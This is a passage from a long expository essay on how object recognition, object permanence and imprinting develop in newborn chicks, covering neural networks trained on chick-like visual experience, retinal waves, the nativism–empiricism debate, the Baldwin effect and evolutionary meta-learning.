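A third requirement for object recognition seems to be experience with surface features. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, compared chicks raised with a solid-looking virtual object and chicks raised with a line drawing of it. In the first experiment, the object turned back and forth through 60 degrees for a week. In the second week, each chick had 168 chances to choose between its object, mostly seen from new angles, and an unfamiliar one shown from the old angle. All 11 chicks raised with the solid object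 recognised it. Of the 12 raised with the drawing, only four did better than chance, despite having more than 100 hours to look at it.

The line-drawing chicks had also become less attached to their object, perhaps because it lacked colour. Wood and Wood therefore repeated the comparison with flat red shapes, either filled in or outlined, and this time both groups became equally attached. Eight of the 12 chicks raised with filled shapes preferred them to new shapes, compared with one of the 10 raised with outlines.

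"Requires" may be slightly too strong. The first experiment used two objects, and the six chicks raised with a drawing of the second did better than chance as a group, though worse than chicks raised with the solid version. Wood and Wood also acknowledge that a chick may recognise its object without preferring it. Even so, most chicks learned very little from more than 100 hours with an outline. Adult pigeons can recognise line drawings of objects, but Wood and Wood suggest that a young visual system may first need to see real surfaces to learn where edges are.

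### Certainty, a closed window or an event that never registers

One possible reason why thousands of swaps failed to change the chicks' minds is that the chicks started out giving practically no weight to the idea that objects can swap places. Being nearly certain that objects do not swap would not have been enough if the chicks followed Bayes' rule. Even if each event favoured swapping by only 1.01 to 1, three thousand events would multiply the odds of swapping by about nine trillion.

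Another possibility is that the chicks had stopped learning about continuity. If retinal waves taught the embryo's brain to expect continuity, as Wood and colleagues suggest, the end of a sensitive period could have fixed that expectation. On the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 173 Justin Wood*, Wood suggested that shutting down early learning may be useful because what an animal learns at one stage can then serve as a foundation for the next. The sensitive period would have had to end before hatching, since the swaps began on the chicks' first day of sight. But visible jumps after hatching did impair object permanence, so learning cannot have stopped entirely.

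The third possibility is that the chicks did not understand the swap as something that had happened to a single object. To learn from it, a chick has to remember which screen the shape went behind, notice that it is now somewhere else, and connect the two. Memory was probably not the problem, since the chicks in the first experiment remembered the right screen for at least a minute. They may have failed to make the connection, for example by treating the shape that appeared as a second, identical one, though they would then still have had to ignore the first one's absence. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects* reports that chicks can register that something is missing, but those chicks were eight days old.

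Steven Byrnes proposes a version that involves no learning. In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), a commentary on the experiment, Byrnes agrees that a bias in a learning system or training by retinal waves could explain the result, and does not know whether thousands of events in four days is a lot of data. But the behaviour might instead come from the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that turns an animal towards interesting things. Byrnes imagines that it keeps a map of the visual field, with an estimate at each point of how likely it is that something worth approaching is there. New sights update the estimates, and when part of the scene moves, its estimates move with it. A chick with such a map would go to the screen that the shape had gone behind. It would also pass the harder test in the first experiment, because the estimate would move with the screen. The map would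 have evolved for a world in which objects do not teleport, and no amount of experience would change that design.

Byrnes calls this a hunch and bases it largely on rodent research. The effect of visible jumps counts against it, since a fixed tracking system should work just as well in a chick that grew up watching an object jump. It could still be right if the jumps impaired something else, such as the chick's ability to recognise the object it had to find. On present evidence, it seems most likely that the chicks either did not connect the two halves of the hidden event or used a tracking system that does not learn. Both explanations allow visible and hidden jumps to have different effects. That difference is harder to explain if the chicks were simply certain that objects move continuously.

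### How the sensitive period opens

Researchers know much more about the window for imprinting than about any window for object permanence. Its opening seems to depend on T3, a thyroid hormone. According to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, the level of T3 in a chick's brain starts to rise on the fifteenth day of incubation and peaks just before hatching, and the sensitive period runs from about the first day after hatching to the third. Imprinting brings more T3 into the brain. McCabe describes experiments in which drugs that stop the body from making T3 out of its precursor stopped chicks from imprinting, while injections of T3 kept the sensitive period open for several more days. But T3 cannot extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching, so McCabe concludes that something else must help to determine when it ends.

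T3 may also control when some predispositions are active. Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, studied chicks' preference for a disc that changes speed over one that moves steadily. Chicks have this preference on the first day after hatching but lose it by the third. Day-old chicks given a drug that blocks T3 production did not show it. Three-day-old females injected with T3 showed it again, but males did not. The injection itself may have affected the birds, because three-day-old females injected with only a salt solution preferred the steady disc. If the result holds up, hormonal changes can remove or restore a chick's prior without any new data.

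### How it closes, and how far a bird can change

Bateson argues that growth helps to open the sensitive period but experience ends it, rejecting the older picture of a window that opens and then shuts. As a bird gets to know its surroundings, it learns to tell familiar things from new ones and then avoids the new ones. Even a chick that lives alone can become familiar with the walls of its cage. The period ends when the bird can make this distinction, whether or not it has finished learning.

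If learning closes the sensitive period, a drug that interferes with learning should keep it open, and some experiments fit this prediction. In one that McCabe describes, chicks given an anaesthetic on the day they hatched could still imprint on a model fowl a week later, while chicks not given it could not. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which chicks need for imprinting, had the same effect. However, chicks' predisposition towards fowl may have contributed to the result.

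Since the bird avoids new things, it gets little chance to learn about them. If it cannot escape, it may eventually form a new attachment, as Salzen and Meyer's chicks did when they had to live with a second ball. Bateson suggests that this flexibility could save a young gull that has lost its parents, if it can get other adults in the colony to feed it. Contact with other chicks can also weaken an attachment. After nine hours of it, chicks that had imprinted on a box or a cylinder had a weaker preference for that object, and the left IMM, the region that stores the imprinting memory, responded to it less.

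The first attachment still has a special status. Cherfas and Scott's chicks went back to their first ball, but they might have done so because they had forgotten both balls and had an unlearned preference for its colour. A later experiment presented two very different objects in both orders, and the chicks eventually returned to whichever they had met first. Chicks that have already switched once can also imprint on a third object.

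This effect of order is awkward for a simple Bayesian account. Likelihood ratios multiply to the same total in any order, so equal experience of two objects should count equally, whichever came first. One way to give the first object more weight is to let the learning rate fall as the bird gets older or more experienced. (This does not by itself explain why the preference switches and then comes back.)

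### When slow learning looks like certainty

A falling learning rate can easily be mistaken for a strong prior. Suppose a chick's expectation that an object will be where it disappeared changes after each event by a simple rule:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it is not. Three imaginary chicks start with an expectation of 90 per cent and then see only swaps. The first learns at a steady rate of 0.01. The second learns at a steady rate of 0.0001, roughly as a learner with a very strong prior would at first. The third starts at 0.01, like the first, but its rate drops by a fifth after every event.

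| Swaps seen | Steady learner | Very slow learner | Learner whose window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 1% | 86% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 55% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 12% | 86% |

After 500 swaps, the second and third chicks look the same, so a single test after a fixed amount of contrary experience cannot distinguish them. The second would eventually change its mind. The third started out as open to evidence as the first, and would have learned something quite different if its first few dozen events had been more informative. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to continue for much longer, vary when the contrary experience begins, or find a way to raise the learning rate again.

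T3 might be a way to do the last of these. *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* (2024) reports that imprinted chicks were more flexible than others in tasks where they had to switch rules or reverse what they had learned. Injecting T3 gave similar flexibility to chicks that had not imprinted. Wood and colleagues' chicks had imprinted on the red shape, so they probably already had this advantage, and a general inability to change their behaviour is unlikely to explain their failure.

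The chicks' expectations about hidden objects may still have become fixed before hatching. Experiments with monitors cannot test this, because chicks see the monitors only after they hatch. An experimenter would have to alter the retinal waves in the egg, so that the first activity in the chick's eyes no longer moved along continuous paths, and then see where the chick searched.

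## Neural networks given the sensory experience of a chick or a child

By the time a chick sees its first object, its genes and three weeks in the egg have already shaped its brain, and experimenters can't undo that. An artificial neural network can start from random connections, and its builders know what structure they have put in. If the network gets a chick's visual experience and then passes the chick's test, that experience must contain enough information for a learner with that structure to pass. Most of this research comes from Justin and Samantha Wood's laboratory at Indiana University, which also ran the object-permanence experiments. The researchers build a virtual copy of a chick's cage, which they call a digital twin, and train networks on what a bird inside it could see.

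### One object, twelve angles

The chick experiments came first. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Justin Wood (2013) hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white plastic chamber with a monitor at either end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape about eight centimetres long, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, the chick took a 20-minute test every hour. One monitor showed the familiar object and the other an unfamiliar one, and a camera recorded which one the chick stayed near. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new to the chick, and each range was tested 14 times.

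The unfamiliar object had the same size and colour as the chick's own object and always appeared from the angle the chick was used to. In most tests it therefore looked more like what the chick had seen, pixel for pixel, than the chick's own object did from its new angle. As a group, the chicks still chose their own object from the familiar angle and from all 11 new ones. Researchers call this view-invariant recognition. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) found that chicks could do this after seeing just three images of an object, 15 degrees apart.

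Wood concluded in 2013 that the newborn brain has powerful built-in machinery for recognising objects, because a single object in a bare white room seemed too little to learn the skill from. This relied on a guess about how much the room could teach, which researchers can test by training a neural network on what a chick would see there.

### A cage in a game engine

To make the twin, the researchers rebuild the chamber in Unity, a program for making video games. A virtual chick with a camera in its head glides to a random spot while looking at the object. It turns its head 30 degrees each way around three axes, then moves to another spot. The camera records 80,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers train a network on these images, freeze its connections so that it can't learn any more, and show it what a chick would see in the test.

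At ten images a second, 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of visual experience. The researchers estimate very roughly that a chick takes in three million images in its first week, so the network seems to need far fewer. But the network goes through its images 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations, while a chick sees each moment once unless its brain replays it.

### Agents that had to find the object

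An early version of the method gave the network a body to control. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised 312 artificial agents in virtual chambers. Each agent processed what it saw with a small convolutional network and learned to act by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. The agents earned reward for seeing novel images, meaning ones they had failed to predict or that differed from earlier ones, not for approaching the object.

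| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed near the object rather than a blank screen | 100% | 37% |
| Recognised it from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Agents that moved at random would pass a test at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 a few times in a hundred, so chance may explain much of the 5 per cent. Another 21 per cent reliably preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like their training images. The agents also varied widely in behaviour, although their designs and rooms were identical, whereas most of the chicks ended up behaving alike.

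The kind of reward may be part of the problem. In a white room, an agent that seeks novelty has a reason to look at the only moving object but no reason to stay with it once it is familiar, whereas chicks come to prefer the familiar after an hour or so. Pak and colleagues thought the weakness lay in memory, decision-making and action, because similar networks had already learned useful visual features from the same rooms. But vision was a problem in a harder task, where Garimella et al. (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, report that none of their artificial chicks learned to separate an object from its background. The agents' representation of the object included whatever had been behind it and did not work against new backgrounds.

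### Learning from the order of events

In the more successful experiments, the virtual chick moved according to a script, and the network received the chick's view without controlling where it went. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, were the first to try this with a transformer, the design behind most language models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches should influence which. Unlike a convolutional network, it does not apply the same small filters everywhere.

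These networks learn by self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled data by predicting or matching parts of it. The version that matters most here is a time-contrast objective, which works like this:

1. The network turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. The training program compares the list for one image with the lists for the next two, which together cover about 300 milliseconds.
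3. It also compares the list with those for all the other images in the batch.
4. It then adjusts the connections so that the list becomes more like those of its two neighbours and less like the rest.

As a formula, the penalty for each image is:

loss = −ln [ (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the image and its two neighbours, the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a batch has ten images, and an untrained network gives every pair the same similarity. The two neighbours account for two ninths of the total, and the loss is 1.50. If τ is 0.5 and training raises the neighbours' similarities to 0.9 and lowers the other seven to 0.1, the neighbours' share rises to 59 per cent and the loss falls to 0.53.

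The formula contains nothing about objects. In the chick's room, the object turns about two degrees between images, so the network learns to treat views a few degrees apart as nearly the same, which links the views in a chain. The seven images that the objective pushes away usually show the same object too, so the network never gets the information that the room contains only one object.

### What the networks could do by 2024

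Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave the 12-angle test to a wide range of networks. They started with five standard training methods that learn from still images and ignore their order. One of these, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image, with different blurring or colours, and trains the network to give them matching outputs. After 10,000 images, the networks trained with these five methods all scored between 68 and 83 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A network that learned layer by layer also did well. It did not send errors back through the whole system, which brains probably cannot do.

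Some of this success came from the design. Pandey and colleagues tested convolutional networks before any training, when their connections were still random:

| Convolutional network | Training method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | time contrast | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The largest network could do most of the task before it had seen anything, while the smallest had to learn nearly all of it. Transformers of every size trained with the time-contrast objective also passed, but scored somewhat lower than convolutional networks.

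Pandey and colleagues also checked whether the same angles were difficult for the networks and the chicks. Every network that used time as its training signal, except the smallest transformer, matched the chicks' average pattern at least as well as a typical chick did. A shared pattern of difficulty is better evidence that the networks resemble chicks than a high score is. However, the comparison covers only 12 angles and two objects, and some angles may be hard for any system that can see.

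### Who recognises the object?

Chicks show their choice by walking to a monitor, but a trained network only outputs numbers. Pandey and colleagues therefore added a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the network's outputs and labels the image "first object" or "second object" depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. They set the weights using correctly labelled test images. In the main test, they gave the classifier labelled examples of both objects from 11 ranges of angles and tested it on the twelfth.

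The chicks had no comparable help. Each saw one object from one range of angles and received no labels. Pandey and colleagues answer that the classifier leaves the network unchanged and only measures what information is easy to read out of it. When they gave the classifier labels from only a single range of angles, the scores fell but stayed well above chance.

Another of their results suggests the objection matters. They trained the same kinds of network on videos of about four hours each, recorded by graduate students wearing head-mounted cameras. These networks had never seen the chick's object, yet they scored about as well on average as those trained on images from the virtual chamber. The test therefore measures whether a network has learned features that separate two objects once someone supplies the labels, not whether it recognises something familiar. Learning such features from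 a white room is impressive, but a chick also has to know which object is its own.

Pandey and colleagues ran one test without labels. They attached a decoder to each trained network and taught it to redraw images of the familiar object from the familiar angles. They then had it redraw both objects from all 12 ranges and measured the errors. A smaller error for the familiar object would count as recognition. The convolutional network and all but the largest of the four transformers passed, but the differences were small compared with the spread between images. Going by the published figures, if one image of each object were picked at random, the error would be smaller for the familiar object about 55 to 57 per cent of the time. A chick that watches for 20 minutes could average over many glimpses, so a weak signal might be enough, but this is a much more modest success than the 80 or 90 per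 cent achieved with labels.

### Through a child's eyes

The same approach can be used with children, though researchers can't control what a child sees. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads. Wood (2024), in *Artificial intelligence tackles the nature–nurture debate*, interprets their study as showing that a system can acquire visual knowledge without innate biases about objects or space.

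The network may have no such biases, but the child who made the film probably does. A head camera records whatever its wearer turns towards. If babies are born inclined to look at faces, as the newborn studies suggest, then a film from a baby's head will contain more faces, better centred, than a film from a camera on a pushchair. Some of what the child brought to the data has become part of the data. (Linda Smith, a developmental psychologist who studies such footage, describes infants as creating their own curriculum.)

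Current systems also have difficulty with video from children when it involves language. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), from Meta, notes that models trained on selected images and captions from the web do badly on sparse footage from infants' head cameras, where the words spoken rarely match what is in view, although children cope with the same input.

### From colour to shape

Grouping unfamiliar objects by shape rather than colour is a more general skill than recognising a familiar object from a new angle. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, asked whether networks could learn it. Chicks do this after growing up with one rotating object that has a different shape and colour on each side.

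The test used 16 objects, combining four shapes with four colours. For each network, Pandey and colleagues measured how similar its outputs were for pairs that shared a colour and for pairs that shared a shape. This method needs no labelled classifier, so it avoids the earlier difficulty. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. After training on views from the virtual chamber, all but the smallest grouped them by shape.

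Pandey and colleagues then took parts of the experience away:

| Views used for training | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| full exploration of the room | shape, except the smallest | shape |
| the same images in random order | colour | no shape learning |
| no head movements | partly shape | shape |
| jumps from place to place | partly shape | shape |
| jumps along one line only | mostly partial | shape |

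The transformers needed varied views in a continuous order. Convolutional networks also needed the continuous order but could learn from less varied views, so assumptions built into their wiring had replaced some of the experience. However, one transformer learned shape while jumping from side to side along a line, so Pandey and colleagues trained ten more copies of it in that condition and ten with full exploration. Four of the ten restricted to the line succeeded, compared with nine of the ten with full exploration. The difference is in the expected direction but not quite significant at the 0.05 level (Fisher exact test, p = 0.06).

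Shape perception depended on how the program altered the images during training, when it turned some grey and shifted the colours of most. Without any alterations, transformers trained on video from adults still relied on colour. Blurring, cropping and flipping made no difference, but either greying or colour-shifting alone was enough to produce shape perception. Because the network must treat a red box and a blue copy of it as the same thing, it in effect learns to ignore colour from the engineer's alterations rather than from the room.

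Pandey and colleagues looked for a natural substitute. In the human eye, the cells that detect colour are concentrated in a small central area, and most of the rest of the retina detects only shades of grey. When they imitated this simply, by keeping colour only in the middle of the adults' video, the larger transformers learned shape without any other changes. They did not learn shape when the colour area was wide, although a more realistic simulation of the retina worked with a wider area too.

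This is a clever answer, but it moves the bias into the eye, which an animal inherits. The filter also imitates human vision. Birds typically have four types of colour-sensing cone, and colour strongly influences what chicks choose to follow, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a filter that imitates a chick's retina before applying the answer to chicks.

In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, a Berkeley group (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) trained networks on many views of natural scenes, with an objective based on how the views fit together in space. They report that these were the first networks to match people at judging three-dimensional shape. This supports the idea that changing views can teach shape, though the training scenes were far richer than a white room.

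### Before the first sight

A chick has some visual input even before it hatches, from the retinal waves that may have taught it to expect continuity. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on this kind of input alone. They generated 160,000 images with a retinal wave simulator, using settings from recordings of chicks. They trained transformers of three sizes on these images with the time-contrast objective, then looked for three features that neuroscientists have found in newborn visual systems.

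The first is that early stages respond to edges. Pandey and colleagues showed the networks lines at ten orientations, ten degrees apart, and compared the outputs with an ideal table in which similarity halves with each step. Trained networks came close to this pattern in their early layers, but untrained ones did not. The second feature is that later stages respond to shape, which they tested with the 16 coloured objects. The third is that each stage takes in a wider part of the image than the one before. They measured this by calculating how much changing each pixel would alter the output of units in the middle of a layer. All three features appeared after training and were stronger with more images.

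Control networks got the same images in scrambled order and developed none of the three features, so the smooth movement mattered. This doesn't show that retinal waves are special. The objective's only assumption is that successive images are related, and scrambling makes that false, so a network could hardly learn much. Comparing the waves with another smooth film, such as drifting clouds, would show whether their particular form matters.

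The shape result may also have a simpler explanation. Retinal waves contain no colour, so a network trained on them gets no practice in using it, much like a network trained on grey images. The 2025 experiments had already shown how much removing colour helps. The edge result is better supported. Albert and colleagues found in 2008 that a very different kind of algorithm also learned to respond to oriented edges from simulated waves, and Pandey, Wood and colleagues (2026) treat edges separately and at more length in *Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves*.

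Pandey and colleagues conclude that if adaptation to the waves is enough, there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. But the experience itself is partly inherited, as with the calls of Gottlieb's duckling embryos. Cells in the animal's own retina generate the waves, and the waves differ between species, so the simulator has different settings for chicks, ferrets, mice, rabbits and turtles.

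The three features also match a chick only loosely. Most of the evidence for them comes from cats, monkeys and people, whose visual cortex has layers, while the corresponding parts of a bird's brain form clusters. Edges, shapes and widening fields are also some way from an expectation that a hidden object will stay where it went. If a wave-trained network were trained in the swapping world of the object-permanence experiment and still searched in the natural place, that would be much stronger support for the idea that waves instil this expectation.

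### How much the networks start with

Pandey and colleagues reasonably call their transformers "generic", meaning that nobody has built in knowledge of objects, shape, space or number. But the transformers are not blank slates in the strict sense, because a true blank slate could not have learned anything.

The largest assumption is in the training objective. Treating neighbouring moments as the same thing assumes that the world changes slowly, and a network trained on the opposite assumption would learn very different things from the same room. The assumption holds almost anywhere on Earth, and there is evidence that brains make it too. In the earlier chick experiments, chicks struggled to learn objects that moved too fast or in abrupt steps. The bias is about as general as a useful one can be, but it is quite close in content to the nativist proposal that animals expect objects to move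 continuously.

Using patches builds in another assumption, that nearby pixels belong together at the scale of a patch. Each patch is a square of eight by eight pixels, which enter the network together. A standard vision transformer also applies the same weights to every patch, which amounts to a coarse convolution, but it has to learn where the patches sit in the picture.

The optimiser, Adam, is a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each connection. Like any learning rule, it reaches some solutions more easily than others. Pandey and colleagues used it for all the transformers in the 2025 and 2026 experiments, so their results don't show how much it contributes. They did vary the size of the networks, and the smallest transformer largely failed to learn shape.

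The virtual chick's body also has programmed behaviors. The chick looks at the object while moving and turns its head in every direction when it stops. When Pandey and colleagues removed the head movements, the transformers learned less about shape. A real chick keeps its eyes on the object because it is predisposed to attend to large moving things. Samantha Wood (2026), in *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, attributes perception to flexible networks joined to "structured, domain-optimized bodies", and a nativist could accept much of that explanation.

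### Generic fitting or core knowledge

Justin Wood has changed his mind since 2013. The 2024 paper he co-wrote quotes his old conclusion about built-in machinery for recognising objects and replaces it with one about generic machinery for learning from time. He goes further in the abstract of his Indiana University talk, *Radical Empiricism*, arguing that knowledge starts from scratch and that brains fit themselves to the world by blind variation and selection, as species do. He says he has results for social preferences and collective behaviour as well as for vision, and sees no need for "mysterious core primitives".

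The primitives are those of Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist who holds that infants start with a few specialised systems for objects, places, number and other agents. These core systems supply abstract concepts that later learning builds on. Giorgio Vallortigara, who tested many of the chicks hatched in the dark, defends a similar view in *Core knowledge as a neuro-ethologist views it* (2024), a commentary on Spelke's work. He argues that comparing species that start life helpless with species that can soon walk and see reveals innate "cognitive priors". He also thinks that these priors, and the sensitive periods in which they appear, could help engineers design plausible artificial minds. Versace, Vallortigara and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about machines in 2018.

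Nativists and empiricists are closer than their labels suggest. Pandey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that both sides agree that genes produce priors for learning, but disagree about whether those priors have specific content. By Buckner's definitions, Wood is therefore a moderate empiricist. Spelke also worked with Wood on the object-permanence experiments. Both sides could accept the conclusion that chicks have an object-like bias, because it leaves open where the bias came from.

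The networks have weakened one argument for core knowledge, namely that chicks learn so fast from so little that they must already have had the knowledge. If a transformer can extract view-invariant features from a white room with one object in it, the room contained more information than it seemed to. The claim that chicks have innate knowledge of shape therefore needs a different argument.

### What a passing score can show

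If a network passes a test given to chicks, its design and training are sufficient for the task. Pandey and colleagues draw this conclusion about shape perception, and add that the ingredients they identified may not be necessary. Their untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1 per cent, entirely because of its design, and their trained 4-layer network scored 77.2 per cent, almost entirely because of experience. A reader could not tell from these scores alone which network had learned, or from a chick's score alone whether its ability was learned or innate.

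Pandey and colleagues accept that both chicks and networks could pass the test by recognising small parts of an object, without representing its whole three-dimensional shape. Human infants may recognise objects in a different way. *Perception of an object's global shape* compared 82 babies, aged 6 to 12 months, with several computer models of vision, and found that a model that represents an object by its inner skeleton best described their behaviour.

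Failures are more informative than successes, because a system can succeed in many ways but is less likely to make a particular mistake by chance. Chicks raised with line drawings mostly fail to recognise their object, and fast-moving objects mislead them. A workshop paper, *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, tested convolutional networks and transformers in digital twins of such experiments. Pandey and colleagues report that transformers, unlike convolutional networks, mirror the chicks' successes and failures. The case that chicks learn in a similar way to transformers will be much stronger if other laboratories find the same with other birds and objects.

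The preferences of chicks that have seen nothing are harder to explain by generic fitting. Some of those chicks ran towards the duck whose head was visible, and others preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that drifted at random. Retinal waves may have prepared their eyes for edges and smooth motion, but it is difficult to see how the waves could teach a chick to recognize a head or to walk towards one. A time-contrast network does not choose where to go, and most of the agents that did have to choose never imprinted.

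## Evolution as the source of priors

The obvious explanation for a chick's unlearned liking for heads is natural selection. Chicks that liked heads found their mothers more often, so they were more likely to survive, breed and pass on whatever genes produced the liking. This explains why a chick's priors fit its world, but not how much detail the genes can carry or why selection leaves anything for the chick to learn.

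### How learning can guide selection

Spalding believed that instincts began as habits that ancestors had learned and passed on. In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested how habits could become instincts without such inheritance. If animals can survive in a new place only by learning a certain skill, those born with part of it learn the rest sooner and leave more offspring. Over many generations, more of the skill may become innate, which is now known as the Baldwin effect.

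Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea in what they believed was its first computer simulation. Each simulated organism has a brain with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to wire it is useful. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Each connection has its own gene, whose three forms set the connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it to learning. On each learning trial, an organism sets all its learnable connections at random, and it stops if it finds the right wiring.

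Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the details. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gets up to 1,000 trials. At the start, half of the genes are learnable, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (trials left when it succeeds / 1,000)

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the right wiring has 20. For organisms in between, the average works out as follows:

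| Genes | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| all 20 right | 20 |
| 15 right, 5 learnable | 19.4 |
| 10 right, 10 learnable | 7.9 |
| 5 right, 15 learnable | 1.3 |
| any wrong | 1 |

Without learning, every row but the first would be 1, and selection could not favor one organism over another until a perfect one appeared by chance. With learning, each extra correct gene helps, as long as none is wrong. Parents pass on only their genes, not the settings they found by guessing.

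*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong forms disappear within about 20 generations. After that, roughly 55 per cent of the genes are right and 45 per cent are still learnable, and the mixture hardly changes. As the table shows, going from five learnable connections to none raises fitness by only 3 per cent, because an organism can guess five settings in about 32 trials. When an animal can learn something quickly, selection to make it innate is therefore weak.

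Twenty generations amount to 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible wirings, but those organisms could make up to 20 million guesses between them. Learning moved most of the search from births to guesses, which use far fewer resources, but it didn't reduce the amount of searching.

Fontanari and Santos object that this shows only that selection favours learning. For the full Baldwin effect, the learned behaviour has to become innate, with no learnable genes left. They therefore ran the simulation until all the organisms were identical. The whole correct wiring became innate in about one run in six. They estimate by extrapolation that without learning this would happen about once in 11 million runs. In one run that they plot, every organism had the learnable form of one connection by generation 91. Since the model has no mutation, every later organism would have had to learn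 that connection.

Hinton and Nowlan also underestimated evolution without learning. They thought that mating would break up a perfect set of genes faster than selection could spread it. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, calculated that a perfect organism leaves slightly more than one perfect offspring on average, so the set can spread. In their simulation without learning, the perfect set took over in 14 of 100 runs. But they started with half of the genes right, which gives each organism about a one in a million chance of being perfect. With a quarter right, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the chance is one in a trillion. How much learning helps therefore depends heavily on how many genes are right at the start, and nobody knows that number for imprinting.

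A hen's individual markings differ from one generation to the next, so a chick has to learn them. Hinton and Nowlan treat this familiar reason for learning as separate from the Baldwin effect. Their simulation implies that a chick may also go on learning things that never change, if it learns them quickly enough. They note in a footnote that an organism can't learn by trial and error unless it can recognise success, so this ability must evolve first. A chick likewise needs some way to tell that it has found a parent before it can learn which object is the parent.

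### Two loops

Machine-learning researchers use a similar arrangement called meta-learning. In the inner loop, a network starts with certain weights and learns one task, as an animal learns during its lifetime. In the outer loop, a program measures how well the network learned, adjusts the starting weights so that it would have learned better, and runs the inner loop again with a new task. The outer loop can also adjust the learning rule.

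A small example shows how an outer loop can choose between inheritance and learning. Suppose a chick has to estimate its mother's size from one unreliable glimpse. It starts with an inherited guess and moves a fraction r of the way towards what it sees. If mothers vary around the inherited guess with variance V, and glimpses vary around the truth with variance S, the average squared error is:

(1 − r)² × V + r² × S

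This is smallest when:

r = V / (V + S)

If all mothers are nearly the same size, V is close to zero, and so is the best r. The chick should trust its inherited guess and almost ignore the glimpse. If V is 9 and S is 1, the best r is 0.9, and the chick should rely mostly on what it sees. An outer loop that adjusted both the guess and r would end up near these values without anyone choosing between nature and nurture. (Bayes' rule gives the same answer when both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, so a small r amounts to a strong prior.)

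In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer (2026) thinks that the debate between nativists and empiricists needs this kind of experiment. Engineers usually start a network with random weights, give it a general, hand-designed learning rule, and train it on enormous amounts of data. When it succeeds, people count this as evidence for empiricism. But the engineers assumed a broadly empiricist design from the start and did not test a nativist one against it. Grimmer compares such networks to submarines, which travel underwater very well but teach a biologist little about fish. A biologist who wanted to understand fins would learn more by building a robot fish and letting its fins evolve.

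Grimmer therefore proposes that simulated genes should set both the starting weights and the learning rule, and that both should evolve through selection for fitness. Selection might favour starting weights that already detect edges, or a learning rule that protects innate connections from change, either of which would fit a nativist view. It might instead favour a rule that learns well in many different domains, which would fit an empiricist view.

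### Why the whole of childhood counts

The outer loop needs a measure of success, and Grimmer derives one from the risk of dying young. Imagine a bird that meets N predators, one after another, before it can breed. It fails to recognise the nth predator with probability fₙ, and each failure kills it with probability ε. Its chance of surviving the nth encounter is then 1 − εfₙ, and its chance of surviving them all is:

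(1 − εf₁) × (1 − εf₂) × … × (1 − εf_N)

If all survivors have the same number of young on average, this product is the bird's fitness, up to a constant. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log fitness = Σ log(1 − εfₙ) ≈ −ε Σ fₙ

The approximation holds when ε is small. Selection therefore acts on performance summed over childhood, not on the bird's final skill. If each mistake is fatal 2 per cent of the time, a bird that makes ten mistakes before mastering the task has a 0.98¹⁰ = 82 per cent chance of surviving, while one that makes 40 has a 45 per cent chance, even if both are perfect afterwards. This sum matches the objective of a method called MAML++, whereas the older MAML counts only performance at the end of training.

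If birds can breed throughout their lives, early mistakes are even more harmful, because they put more future offspring at risk. This fits imprinting, since a duckling that took a month to identify its mother would probably not live long enough to benefit. Grimmer concedes that a safe period in infancy would change how much early mistakes matter, and parents that guard their young provide such a period.

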